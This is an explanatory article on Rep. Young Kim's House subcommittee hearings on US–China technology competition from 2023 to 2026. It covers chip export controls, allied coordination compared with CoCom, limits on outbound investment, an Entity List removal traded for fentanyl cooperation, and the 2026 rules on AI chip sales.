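# Young Kim's House subcommittee hearings on technology competition with China, 2023–2026

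## The subcommittee and its hearings on China and technology

Young Kim, a California Republican, has served in the US House of Representatives since January 2021. Since February 2023 she has chaired the House Foreign Affairs subcommittee responsible for East Asia, which was called the Subcommittee on the Indo-Pacific in the 118th Congress (2023–24) and the Subcommittee on East Asia and the Pacific in the 119th (2025–26). Kim used it in both Congresses to press a case about China and technology, though only one of its hearings, on 17 January 2024, had emerging technologies as its subject. The others covered chips, AI and minerals as part of a different subject, usually supply chains, trade or economic coercion (using trade, investment or supplies to punish or pressure another country or company).

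Kim grew up in South Korea in the aftermath of the Korean War. She worked for Ed Royce, a California state senator and later a congressman, for 21 years and served two years in the state Assembly before being elected to Congress in 2020, according to MyNewsLA's *Kim Acknowledges Loss to Calvert in Congressional Race* (2026). The Office of Rep. Young Kim (2023) said that before becoming chair, she had been vice ranking member of the previous Congress's Asia subcommittee and had served on the China Task Force, a group of House Republicans.

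Much of Kim's legislation is meant to help allies. Her KOALA Act proposed an exemption for Australia in defence technology trade. In *Protecting Emerging Technologies for Peace and Stability in the Indo-Pacific* (2024), the House Foreign Affairs Committee's transcript of the January 2024 hearing, Kim says the act contributed significantly to the version that became law in that year's defence bill. She also joined Ami Bera, a California Democrat and the subcommittee's ranking member (the senior member of the minority party), in introducing the Countering Economic Coercion Act of 2023, which would let the president send rapid economic support to partners under Chinese pressure.

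Kim's time as chair ends in January 2027. California voters approved new district lines in 2025, and Kim ended up in the same district as another sitting Republican, Ken Calvert. The Associated Press declared Calvert the winner on 9 November 2026, in a report carried by ABC News, *Republican Ken Calvert wins reelection to U.S. House* (2026). Kim conceded that night, with the count at 98,455 to 85,145. She would have lost the chair even if she had won the election, because Democrats took both chambers on 3 November and the majority party controls the committee chairs, as Hwang (2026) points out in *All Four Korean Americans in the 120th Congress*. Any of her bills that have not become law by January will lapse, and somebody else will have to reintroduce them.

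### How a hearing works

The chair picks the subject and most of the witnesses. House rules let the minority party call its own witnesses, usually one at a subcommittee hearing. *Rules of the Committee on Foreign Affairs, 119th Congress* (2025) normally requires the committee to announce a hearing at least a week ahead, and it requires witnesses to file their written testimony two business days before they appear. At the hearing they give only a short summary, which Kim has asked them to keep to five minutes.

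Then members take turns asking questions for five minutes each, including the time witnesses take to answer. This is one reason so many disagreements in the transcripts end unresolved. The chair can allow longer questioning, up to 30 minutes, if the ranking member agrees and the minority gets equal time. She can also allow another round. Members sometimes send further questions in writing, and the answers go into the printed record. Witnesses may correct the grammar of what they said but may not change its substance.

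Government officials testify to defend current policy, whichever party holds the White House. Witnesses from think tanks and companies, like the four in May 2023, are freer to call that policy a mistake. All three witnesses in January 2024 were Biden administration officials answering to a Republican chair. By the summer of 2026, the officials testifying worked for President Trump, and Kim was questioning her own party's government.

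A subcommittee cannot make rules, block chip sales or blacklist companies. It can only hold hearings, take evidence, question officials on the record, and report to the full committee on the bills and other matters the full committee refers to it. The full committee's chair can take over its work at any time.

An exchange in July 2023 suggests how little even a senior chairman can force the executive branch to do. Michael McCaul of Texas, who then led the full committee, spoke at a budget hearing of Kim's subcommittee, published as *Achieving Peace Through Strength in the Indo-Pacific* (2023). He complained that a new licensing policy for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, had still not come out, though Commerce Department officials had told him about seven months earlier that it was done. He had asked the State Department for documents that might explain the delay, then subpoenaed one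 of them. He received a reply the night before the hearing and considered it insufficient.

### Export controls and the terms around them

Export controls require a government licence, often refused, to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS also restricts exports by buyer, through its Entity List of foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled US goods without a licence.

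Export controls on chips come up more than any others in Kim's hearings. In October 2022, BIS restricted China's access to advanced computing chips, items needed for some supercomputers, and equipment for making advanced semiconductors. It widened the restrictions a year later. Bera said at the January 2024 hearing that the restrictions went further than any previous administration's.

The usual reason for restricting chips that a Chinese hospital or online shop might want to buy is military-civil fusion, China's policy of joining civilian and military research and industry, so that technology sold to one can reach the other. C.S. Eliot Kang, then an assistant secretary of state, testified at the same hearing that the policy lowers American confidence that exports to China will stay in civilian use. Kim paired military-civil fusion with Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that Beijing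 published in 2015 to make the country a leader in high-technology manufacturing and less dependent on foreign suppliers. The two policies raise separate concerns, the first about who ends up with a technology and the second about who can produce it.

Export controls do not restrict outbound investment, which in these hearings means American investment in Chinese companies developing sensitive technology. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Standing United Against the People's Republic of China's Economic Aggression* (2023), Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, gave the example of FemtoMetrix, a small Californian maker of chip-inspection tools. The company was suing three former employees who, it said, had taken its trade secrets to a rival in China. Americans could still invest in the rival while the case was in court.

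### The hearings

Twelve of the subcommittee's hearings concern technology, some only slightly. They include the July 2023 budget hearing, where almost all the discussion of technology came from McCaul.

| Date | Hearing | Witnesses and bearing on technology |
|---|---|---|
| 18 May 2023 | Standing United Against the People's Republic of China's Economic Aggression and Predatory Practices | Alon Raphael (FemtoMetrix), Derek Scissors (American Enterprise Institute), Matthew Reynolds (Center for Strategic and International Studies), David Feith (Center for a New American Security). Theft of chip-tool technology; American money in Chinese firms |
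| 18 July 2023 | Achieving Peace Through Strength in the Indo-Pacific | Daniel Kritenbrink (State), Michael Ronning (US Agency for International Development). Huawei licences; China's ban on the American chipmaker Micron |
| 17 January 2024 | Protecting Emerging Technologies for Peace and Stability in the Indo-Pacific | Nathan Fick and C.S. Eliot Kang (State), Thea Rozman Kendler (BIS). Chip controls, AI, work with allies |
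| 21 March 2024 | Commerce as Statecraft | Kin Moy and Matt Murray (State), Pamela Phan (Commerce). American business as an instrument of security policy |
| 25 February 2025 | Missed Milestones | Four years of US policy in the region |
| 14 May 2025 | National Economic Security, Advancing U.S. Interests Abroad | Economic tools in foreign policy, with slides from William Norris |
| 10 June 2025 | Building Bridges, Countering Rivals | Chinese influence in Southeast Asia |
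| 15 July 2025 | Breaking China's Chokehold on Critical Mineral Supply Chains | Minerals that chips, batteries and weapons need |
| 15 April 2026 | Helping American Businesses Win Abroad | Jim Golsen (Meridian International Center), Christina Sharkey (Edge Partners), Arun Venkataraman (Covington & Burling). Government support for US companies competing with Chinese ones |
| 25 June 2026 | Implementing an America First Approach in the East Asia and Pacific Region | Michael DeSombre (State). Critical minerals, among other subjects |
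| 14 July 2026 | More Bang for the Buck | David Fogel (Commerce), Caleb Orr (State). Which department should run commercial diplomacy |
| 22 July 2026 | Charting a New Course | China's dominance in shipbuilding |

Kendler is the only BIS official in the table. The March 2024 panel, as listed in Hill Heat's *Commerce as Statecraft*, already leaned toward trade promotion. After it was renamed, the subcommittee moved further in that direction with the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *National Economic Security, Advancing U.S. Interests Abroad* (2025) and two hearings in 2026 on commercial diplomacy, the help that American officials give American companies abroad.

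A few of these dates are hard to confirm from the committee's own pages because its index of the subcommittee's work, *East Asia and Pacific Subcommittee (119th Congress)*, lists each hearing by the day its notice was posted. POPVOX's congressional tracker, *East Asia and Pacific Subcommittee*, gives the actual meeting dates for 2026. The index lists "More Bang for the Buck" under 12 May, when the committee posted notice of a 19 May hearing with Fogel as the only witness. An early version of House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that original plan. The subcommittee held the hearing on 14 July, jointly with the South and Central Asia Subcommittee and with Orr added to the witness list.

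The committee's press release on the hearing of 15 April 2026, *East Asia and the Pacific Subcommittee Chairwoman Young Kim Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026), has "subcommittee hearing" in the headline but "full committee hearing" in the first sentence. The headline is right. Kim opened by welcoming people to a joint hearing of her subcommittee and the Middle East and North Africa subcommittee, according to the text released by the Office of Rep. Young Kim (2026). The notice in House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Helping American Businesses Win Abroad* (2026) also lists those two subcommittees, with Kim and Michael Lawler of New York as chairs.

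The table leaves out hearings on Burma (November 2025) and fentanyl (June 2026). It also leaves out a hearing on repression by China and North Korea. The committee announced that hearing in *Lives, not Leverage* (2026) and scheduled it for 16 September 2026, after the table's last entry.

### Who handles export controls

On paper, Kim's subcommittee does not oversee export controls. Under Rule 14 of the committee's 2025 rules, the full committee keeps that subject, including licensing policy for goods with both civilian and military uses. The rule assigns each regional subcommittee one of the State Department's regional bureaus and some offices unrelated to its region. Kim's subcommittee covers East Asia and the Pacific, the under secretary of state for economic growth, energy and the environment, and the US International Development Finance Corporation, which invests public money in projects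 abroad. When Kim took the renamed post, her office said the job also covered the US Agency for International Development, but the rules put that agency under the Africa Subcommittee.

Under these rules, Kim's subcommittee portfolio includes none of the three offices whose officials testified at her January 2024 hearing, her only one on emerging technologies. Kendler's bureau, BIS, falls to the full committee. The State Department's cyberspace bureau, which Fick ran, and its nonproliferation bureau, which Kang ran, now belong to the Europe Subcommittee. Kim could still have called them, since a regional subcommittee shares oversight of other panels' subjects where they affect its region. But the offices in her own portfolio were the economic ones, which probably helps explain why the later hearings were about commerce and minerals.

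Practice has been looser than the rules. The South and Central Asia Subcommittee, chaired by Bill Huizenga of Michigan, was scheduled to consider the BIS budget on 12 June 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Subcommittee Hearing Notice* (2025) gave the subject as "Export Controls and the AI Arms Race". Rule 14 does not assign BIS to that subcommittee by name, though the full committee's chair may refer other matters to a regional subcommittee. Huizenga's subcommittee held another hearing on AI chips in November 2025.

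The full committee held the other main ones, in January and July 2026. The argument at the first was over the Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to China, which a witness attacked in testimony published as FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026). (FDD is the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank.)

The full committee could also take up subjects within Kim's remit. On 24 February 2026 it heard from Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state whose economic bureaus her subcommittee oversees. Helberg's Pax Silica initiative aims to secure supply chains from energy and minerals to advanced manufacturing. In her opening remarks, which the committee published as *Rep. Young Kim Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing* (2026), Kim promoted a critical minerals bill she had introduced with Bera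 and Brian Mast of Florida, the full committee's chairman.

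## Kim's case for withholding technology together with allies

Kim set out her basic argument on 18 May 2023, at a hearing on Chinese economic coercion. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's transcript, she proposed three steps. First, American money and technology should stop going to China where they help it coerce others. Second, if Beijing will not change the coercive parts of its economy, the United States should act on technology transfers and subsidies to make that system costlier to maintain. Third, Washington should build a coalition of countries, particularly in the Indo-Pacific, that take the same measures.

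The rest of the plan depends heavily on the coalition, because China can often buy elsewhere what the United States alone refuses to sell. Matthew Reynolds of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Bera at the same hearing that export controls imposed by one country alone can have loopholes, and that limits on investment would have the same problem. Kim said that even a few countries acting together could undermine central Chinese strategies, and that she wanted every act of coercion against an aligned country to fail.

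She and Ed Case, a Hawaii Democrat, had also just introduced a bill to create trial "economic defense response teams", which would give emergency technical help to countries under economic pressure. When she asked Derek Scissors what else the American response lacked, he said credibility. He said later in the hearing that allies would not rally to the United States while American money and technology kept flowing to China, but he thought they would often follow if it moved first. His example was the screening of foreign takeovers, which other countries began to look at after Congress tightened the American rules. Kim ended the hearing by saying that America must lead and then bring its allies along.

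### Sharing with allies, January 2024

Kim opened her January 2024 hearing on emerging technologies by citing China's intentions as one of two reasons the region mattered. She quoted Xi Jinping's 2013 remark at the Chinese Academy of Sciences that advanced science and technology is a national weapon. Since then, she said, Xi had used military-civil fusion and Made in China 2025 to try to overtake the United States and strengthen the Chinese military.

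Kim also argued that the United States could not stay ahead alone. She named Japan, South Korea and Singapore as three of the world's ten leading countries in high-end technology, and wanted fewer barriers to working with them on research, development and manufacturing. In return, they would have to keep shared or jointly developed technology away from the Chinese Communist Party.

Kim used the KOALA Act as her example of the first half. In her prepared text, which her office released, she ties the act's exemption for Australia to the law implementing AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The official transcript mistakenly has Kim saying that the law will work only if "states" implement it correctly. The prepared text shows she meant the State Department, which had to grant Australia the exemption.

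A year later, Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, told the subcommittee that Congress had already done the hard work of reforming the arms-export rules, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Missed Milestones* (2025). But he said the part of AUKUS that covers advanced technology had not yet produced any quick successes. He wanted some within 12 to 24 months, because Japan, South Korea and India might then join particular projects.

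### The CoCom comparison

Kim made her boldest proposal in her closing statement in January 2024. Questioning had ended, so none of the three officials testifying replied to it.

Kim argued that any technology developed under Xi can and will serve human rights abuses and military aggression, so the United States and its allies had to protect their own technology and set the rules for its use. She pointed to the period after the Second World War, when the United States set up NATO and CoCom, the committee through which it and its allies withheld strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. In her account, America guaranteed its allies' security, and in return they helped deny technology to the adversary. Today, she said, "an adversary is inside our export control regimes". She proposed going back to small groups of allies and partners.

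CoCom operated from Paris from 1950 to 1994 without a treaty. Its members were most of the NATO countries, Japan and, in its later years, Australia. They kept common lists of controlled goods, and a government that wanted to sell the Soviet bloc one of the more sensitive items had to submit the sale to the committee, where any other member could block it. Some sales still evaded the controls. In the 1980s, for example, a Toshiba subsidiary sold the Soviet Union machine tools for shaping submarine propellers.

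Countries now coordinate export controls through four multilateral regimes, whose members agree on which goods to control. One covers nuclear goods, another missiles, and a third chemical and biological weapons. The fourth, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers conventional arms and most other goods with both civilian and military uses, including chips and the machines that make them. Its members decide by consensus which goods to list, and each government then makes its own licensing decisions.

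Kim did not name the adversary, but Russia fits best. It belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement and two of the other export control regimes, while China belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Wassenaar decides by consensus, so it cannot add a new kind of chipmaking tool to its control list unless Russia agrees.

A smaller group without Russia would solve that problem, but it would not by itself restore each member's power to stop another's sales, which also made CoCom strict. Allies would have to give Washington and one another a say over their own companies' exports. The security bargain would not fully apply either, because the United States has defence treaties with Japan, South Korea and Australia but not with Singapore, which Kim had named that same afternoon as a country she needed.

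### Whether the allies can and will join

Before Young Kim made her proposal, Thea Rozman Kendler of BIS gave the hearing evidence for and against it. In its favor, 39 economies adopted substantially similar controls on exports to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, which shows that a large group can act together without Moscow's consent. When Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked what might carry over to China, Kendler pointed to the working relationships that officials had built, especially with Japan and South Korea. She said these officials now discussed emerging technologies as well.

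But Kendler also described a legal obstacle. She said the four regimes are so basic to export control for most of the world and for certain American partners that national law may not provide for controls adopted any other way. Such a government could agree with Kim's closing statement and still need new legislation before it could act. Kendler did not name the partners.

Kendler was less worried than Kim about the existing system. When Ann Wagner, a Missouri Republican, asked where the biggest gaps in the region's protection of technology were, Kendler said there were no big ones. But her answer was mostly about American controls, so it is little evidence about those of other countries.

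C.S. Eliot Kang of the State Department was more worried. Young Kim, who was about to visit Singapore, Malaysia and Vietnam, had asked in her opening what Southeast Asian countries were doing to protect critical technology. Kang later told Andy Kim that some countries in the region lacked basic laws on strategic trade, and that China was the largest trading partner for many of them, so their political will was also in doubt. Money and training can help with the laws. Kang said the department was already using a fund from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law subsidising American chipmaking, with a focus on chip packaging in Southeast Asia. Trade with China is a much harder problem, one that CoCom never faced on this scale because its members did little business with the Soviet bloc.

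Andy Kim called this a weak-link problem and complained that officials talked too much about the partners who were already doing well. His point suggests that a small group of countries is not a complete answer. If Japan and the Netherlands refuse to sell China a machine, but a trader in a country with no export law can buy it and send it on, the group has achieved less than it seems. This matters less for a machine the size of a bus, which is hard to smuggle and needs its maker's engineers, than for cheap electronics. William Keating, a Massachusetts Democrat, raised the allied components that had turned up in Iranian drones used against Ukraine, and Kang replied that many of these were close to commodity items and difficult to control. Often the countries concerned did not know that their companies were the source.

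Nathan Fick, then the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, argued for "digital solidarity", which meant building up technology together with allies, from undersea cables to AI. He called digital sovereignty, the idea that a country can go it alone, one of the most pernicious terms in the field. Digital solidarity is closer to the sharing half of Kim's plan than to the withholding half. It gives a country a reason to stay close to the United States, but not obviously a reason to turn down Chinese customers. Kim had asked Fick which technologies had strong diplomatic structures behind them and which did not. He named cybersecurity training as one area of close cooperation, but her time ran out before he named any areas where those structures were lacking.

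Even a close ally can be reluctant to withhold technology. In May 2023 Scissors complained that South Korea's exemption from the October 2022 chip controls undermined their purpose. The exemption let Samsung and SK Hynix keep equipping their own factories in China. He also said he was unhappy with the South Korean government and its companies over export controls. Kim did not discuss this with him, though it is awkward for her argument. South Korea has an American security guarantee, advanced technology and long experience of Chinese pressure, so if the CoCom bargain needs exceptions there, it will probably be hard to maintain anywhere.

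Still, several witnesses thought small groups were the realistic choice. David Feith, a former State Department official, told Kim in May 2023 that the G7 would be an excellent coalition but the European Union's 27 members made it complicated. He suggested starting with the AUKUS countries, perhaps plus Japan, or with the Quad (the United States, Japan, Australia and India). Scissors wanted any new organisation to deal only with China, because each additional country would bring different interests. Gregory Poling of the Center for Strategic and International Studies made a similar argument about maritime disputes in June 2025, recorded in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Building Bridges, Countering Rivals* (2025). He said that ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian nations, will never have a coherent position on the South China Sea, and that the countries with claims there should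 form their own group.

The public record cannot settle how far governments had already got. Kang said that some export control diplomacy stays inside confidential exchanges.

### What changed in 2025

Kim's opening statement of 25 February 2025, five weeks after Trump returned to office, was more partisan. She called the Biden administration's China strategy shortsighted in many ways and asked why the United States had failed to punish the Chinese Communist Party when punishment was clearly warranted. One witness, Craig Singleton of FDD, largely agreed, describing the Biden years as diplomacy without much deterrence and asking for stronger export controls. Fontaine, by contrast, said the administration had shifted its economic effort from trade agreements to defensive measures, including the chip controls. Kim's charge of inaction is therefore hard to sustain on technology. The Biden administration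 did more of the withholding she had called for in 2023 than its predecessors had, even if she thought it too little.

Kim still said that engagement with South Korea, Japan, the Quad and ASEAN had to stay steadfast whatever happened in domestic politics. But she does not mention CoCom or export controls in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's transcript. She talked more about what the United States could offer, warning that without real economic incentives its friends were sliding into deeper trade dependence on China.

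She came closest to the old theme when she asked about a united front with allies against Chinese theft of intellectual property. Citing the FBI, she said the theft cost up to $600 billion a year. The witnesses mostly described steps the United States could take itself. Singleton talked about screening universities' Chinese partnerships, an area where he said Canada was ahead. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute wanted to keep Chinese companies' products out of the American market if they were based on stolen technology, and Fontaine suggested offensive cyber operations.

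By the time of a hearing on ASEAN on 10 June 2025, Kim had also changed her mind about the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, Biden's substitute for a regional trade agreement. In February she had said it could provide a path forward. At the hearing she grouped it with the Trans-Pacific Partnership, the trade pact that Trump left in 2017, as an effort that had failed to deliver meaningful market access. She again did not raise export controls, but she cited a 2025 survey in which 52.3 per cent of Southeast Asian respondents preferred the United States to China.

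Lynn Kuok of the Brookings Institution pointed out that the survey had finished in mid-February, before Trump's tariffs of 2 April. A year earlier, 50.5 per cent had chosen China. Barbara Weisel, a former US trade negotiator, said that these countries saw the tariffs as a more immediate threat than Chinese dominance and would now avoid antagonising Beijing. Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, disagreed. He said the region's officials told him privately that they wanted to choose the United States, and he expected the tariffs to end in deals that brought their economies closer to America's. Kim did not take a side. If Weisel is right, the president from Kim's own party was making the coalition harder to build.

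### Chipmaking equipment in late 2026

Chipmaking equipment should be the best case for Kim's small group, because few countries make the advanced machines. Japan and the Netherlands each introduced their own controls in 2023 after talks with Washington. That May, Feith told Kim's subcommittee that the new American and allied controls were a step in the right direction.

In late 2026, the debate is over how much further controls should go and who should decide. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would press allies to restrict both the sale and the maintenance of advanced chipmaking equipment for China (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). It would give them 150 days to align their controls (EconoTimes, *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access*). The bill covers immersion deep ultraviolet machines, which print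 circuits by shining light through a film of water, and support for those already in China. The main supplier, the Dutch company ASML, could lose up to $9 billion in sales (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026).

The Dutch government opposes the bill, and in mid-November it called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online reported later objections in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). On 25 November Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own export control decisions. Five days later the EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, voiced serious concerns, and before a summit on 2 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise".

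CoCom would also have let other governments block a Dutch sale, but it would have given the Netherlands the same power over American sales. The MATCH Act gives the Dutch no comparable power. Scissors's warning about credibility applies here too, because Washington is asking the Dutch to give up business in China while it still allows Nvidia's H200 chips to be sold there case by case, as Faisal (2026) notes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

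Congress may decide the matter within weeks. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding chip-export measures to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal counts three bills, but lawmakers had been pushing at least four in November, including the MATCH Act, so the MATCH Act may be left out.

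## Disputes over export controls, AI chips and investment in China

### Theft and American investment

Alon Raphael testified at the May 2023 hearing as an alleged victim of Chinese technology theft. He runs FemtoMetrix, which makes tools for finding hidden flaws in advanced chips without damaging them. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's transcript, he said that a vice president resigned in September 2020 and two other employees soon followed, taking thousands of files with them. Each had known only part of the technology, but he said that together they knew enough to start a rival in China, Weichong Semiconductor. He said they had pitched the new business to FemtoMetrix's customers while still employed there, using product pictures that still had FemtoMetrix's name on them.

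FemtoMetrix sued in 2022, but Raphael expected little help from the courts. Winning might keep Weichong out of other countries, but in practice he could not enforce a judgment in China. He also worried that his own inspection tool would soon be obsolete if the leading chipmakers installed Weichong's, because the software in these tools improves as it examines more chips. He said such a tool takes eight to ten years to develop and costs $20 million to $100 million or more.

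Raphael told one side of a lawsuit, and nobody at the hearing spoke for Weichong. He said the case was typical but gave no other example. In the pattern he described, one Chinese venture capitalist funds a copycat company, and then other funds offer to invest in the weakened American original to learn the rest of its secrets.

Limits on American investment would not have stopped the alleged theft, but Derek Scissors was objecting to what happened afterward. He said a Chinese company that steals successfully gets subsidies and becomes more attractive to American investors. He proposed that if the United States will not let China buy a technology, it should not let Americans pay to develop that technology in China.

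Scissors said that American investment in Chinese stocks and bonds rose by $780 billion between 2017 and 2020, during Trump's tariff fight with Beijing. "I really would like someone to declare a trade war on me," he said. But the figure covers stocks and bonds of every kind, so it does not show how much money reached companies developing sensitive technology. Higher prices may also account for some of the rise.

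In January 2024, Ami Bera asked about American money in Chinese start-ups. Thea Rozman Kendler of BIS told him that controlled technology stays controlled whoever is investing. C.S. Eliot Kang then said that export controls mostly deal with tangible goods, while venture capital also brings knowledge and know-how. He called this "a glaring gap". His point answers an obvious objection to Scissors's rule, that China has plenty of money of its own. Kendler and Kang can both be right if Kang meant advice that no control list describes, such as how to run a chip company or whom to hire.

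Hardly anyone at the two hearings opposed limits on investment in China altogether. Bera came closest, calling himself "a free market guy" who was reluctant to tell companies where to invest, though he accepted that the risk had grown. There was more disagreement about how to set the limits. Andy Barr wanted to let capital flow by default and sanction particular Chinese companies already on US government lists, so that investors would know which ones were off limits. Scissors called this an excellent first step but said Congress also had to consider critical technologies. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, gave one reason in January 2024, saying that China can always create a start-up "as sinless as a newborn babe" that Washington would have no grounds to sanction.

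The law has since moved much closer to what Scissors wanted. President Biden issued an executive order in August 2023, and Treasury rules under it took effect in January 2025. They ban some American investments in Chinese companies working on semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and require investors to report others. Scissors had asked for a statute, because executive orders are easier to undo. Congress passed one in December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. It adds hypersonic systems and high-performance computing to the technologies covered, and gives the Treasury until March 2027 to write new regulations. It also lets the president sanction Chinese defence and surveillance companies, which is close to what Barr wanted. But the Treasury rules exempt publicly traded securities, so most of the investment counted in Scissors's $780 billion figure would still be legal.

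### What the controls cost

Sherman also made a case against refusing export licences. He told Kendler that when BIS refuses a licence, a company in another country makes the sale and grows stronger from it. Business also goes elsewhere if BIS takes too long to approve a licence. He added that officials are most likely to face criticism for approving something they should have refused, which gives them a reason to be too strict.

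Sherman wanted officials to recognise that both answers can harm national security. He did not advocate open trade with China. Earlier in the same five minutes, he had complained that American satellite owners and insurers, who wanted safer launches, once gave the Chinese ideas for better rockets.

Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, said that Silfex, a large employer in his district, risked losing many jobs because it could not export its silicon wafers, which he called "more of a commodity". He doubted that the restriction achieved much, since China was doing fine on commodity-grade chips. But Silfex belongs to Lam Research, a leading American maker of chipmaking machines, and specialises in silicon parts for such machines. Its business was therefore closer to the trade that BIS meant to restrict than Davidson suggested.

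Kendler said that the controls were "calibrated and tailored" for advanced technologies that China could not get elsewhere. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), likewise describes the October 2022 chip rule as a calibrated approach. If Kendler was right, Sherman's foreign competitor would have nothing comparable to sell, at least at first. But she would not discuss Silfex in public and offered to follow up with Davidson's staff. She had also told Ann Wagner that BIS generally sets a minimum performance level, so that its controls automatically cover better products as they appear. If BIS does not raise that level as the industry improves, the controls will gradually cover ordinary products too.

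Kendler said that the Entity List, which restricts particular buyers, had 787 entities based in China and that the Biden administration had added 303 of them, many for shipping goods to Russia. Those additions, made over three years, were 39 per cent of the total. The count shows that BIS was active, but it is poor evidence of whether the controls were narrow, since a listed entity can be a huge manufacturer or a small trader. Scissors thought BIS had done too little, and complained in May 2023 that under both Trump and Biden it had ignored part of a 2018 law that called for controls on "foundational" technology.

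Sherman and Davidson did not quantify the losses, and Kendler did not quantify the benefits. More than two years later, the chairmen of the House intelligence and foreign affairs committees said that controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment had strengthened the American lead in AI. Their statement, the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026), followed a classified briefing, so the public cannot check the evidence.

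### Trading a listing for help on fentanyl

Kim spent most of her questioning time in January 2024 on one Entity List entry, the Institute of Forensic Science, which belongs to China's Ministry of Public Security. The first Trump administration had listed the institute in 2020 over abuses in Xinjiang, which Kim said involved the use of genomics against Uyghur Muslims. The Biden administration removed it from the list in November 2023, the month Biden met Xi Jinping in San Francisco.

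Kim asked who had decided on the removal. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's transcript, Kendler answered that the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments must all agree to remove an entity. Kang said that the removal "allowed us to get better cooperation from China" on fentanyl. Kim asked how long before the summit the departments had made the decision, and Kendler offered to get back to her. Kim then said that human rights should not be a bargaining chip for high-level meetings.

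Barr was harsher, comparing the institute's genetic testing to the crimes of Nazi Germany. Kendler replied that she was the granddaughter of a survivor. She said that human rights and fentanyl deaths both mattered deeply to the administration, that the listing had hindered Chinese action against drugs, and that protecting national security sometimes requires trade-offs. About a hundred entities remained on the list over abuses in Xinjiang. Barr disputed the need for a trade-off. He wanted to sanction Chinese makers of fentanyl ingredients and objected to making a concession first in the hope that Beijing would change.

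When Barr asked what the United States had received, Kang mentioned increased Chinese enforcement and new regulation of the chemicals used to make fentanyl. Kim said the Orange County Sheriff's Department was telling her that more fentanyl was coming across the southern border. Kang suggested that the measures would take time to have an effect because traffickers would still have stock to sell, but he admitted his answer was incomplete.

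It was too early for either of them to know. The joint working group on drugs, whose results Kim was asking about, first met on 30 January, almost two weeks later. In September 2024 China brought three more fentanyl ingredients under control. American deaths involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, fell by more than a third that year. But overdose deaths had begun to fall in 2023, before China could have done much in return for the removal, and many other things affect them. In February 2025 Trump put tariffs on Chinese goods, saying that Beijing was still not doing enough. The later record supports Kendler's claim that the trade produced some cooperation, but does not show that this saved many lives or that Barr's sanctions would have worked better.

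The Trump administration later made its own bargain over the Entity List. In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Six weeks later it suspended the change until 9 November 2026, while China agreed to license exports of rare earths and several other minerals, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. More was at stake than in the institute's case, because the suspension helped the affiliates of every listed company. By November 2026 lawmakers were also criticising Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the administration's refusal to add dozens of Chinese companies to a trade blacklist, Reuters reported.

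### How officials explained the AI chip rules

Kendler and Kang defended the October 2022 and October 2023 chip rules on military grounds. Kendler said the 2023 update would help keep the most advanced chips from supporting Chinese military work, such as modelling hypersonic missiles with AI. Kang, whose bureau works to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, said AI can help develop or improve them. He said officials protected such technology for national security, not economic competitiveness. Kim had the broader aim of keeping America technologically superior, which is hard to separate from competitiveness.

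The 2023 update was partly intended to curb evasion. Companies had to notify BIS before exporting certain chips that fell just below the performance limit, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. Kendler said the update also required licences for exports to third countries through which chips might reach China. Kang acknowledged that restricted chips were still "popping up in Chinese companies" and attributed this partly to existing stock.

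Nobody at the January 2024 hearing discussed whether AI systems might be unsafe or hard to control. Nathan Fick mentioned AI as one of the technologies to build with allies, and otherwise it came up as something that could improve China's weapons. The May 2023 witnesses did not discuss AI at all. Brian Mast, the full committee's chairman, went further in March 2026, saying AI chips shape decisions about using nuclear weapons, including who strikes first. But in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, his concern is also whose AI improves faster.

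### Chip sales to China in 2026

In January 2026 the Trump administration relaxed the policy that Kendler had defended. The Bureau of Industry and Security had presumed that it would refuse licences to export certain advanced chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. Chinese buyers would have to screen their own customers, including remote users, and an independent laboratory would have to test every shipment before it left the United States.

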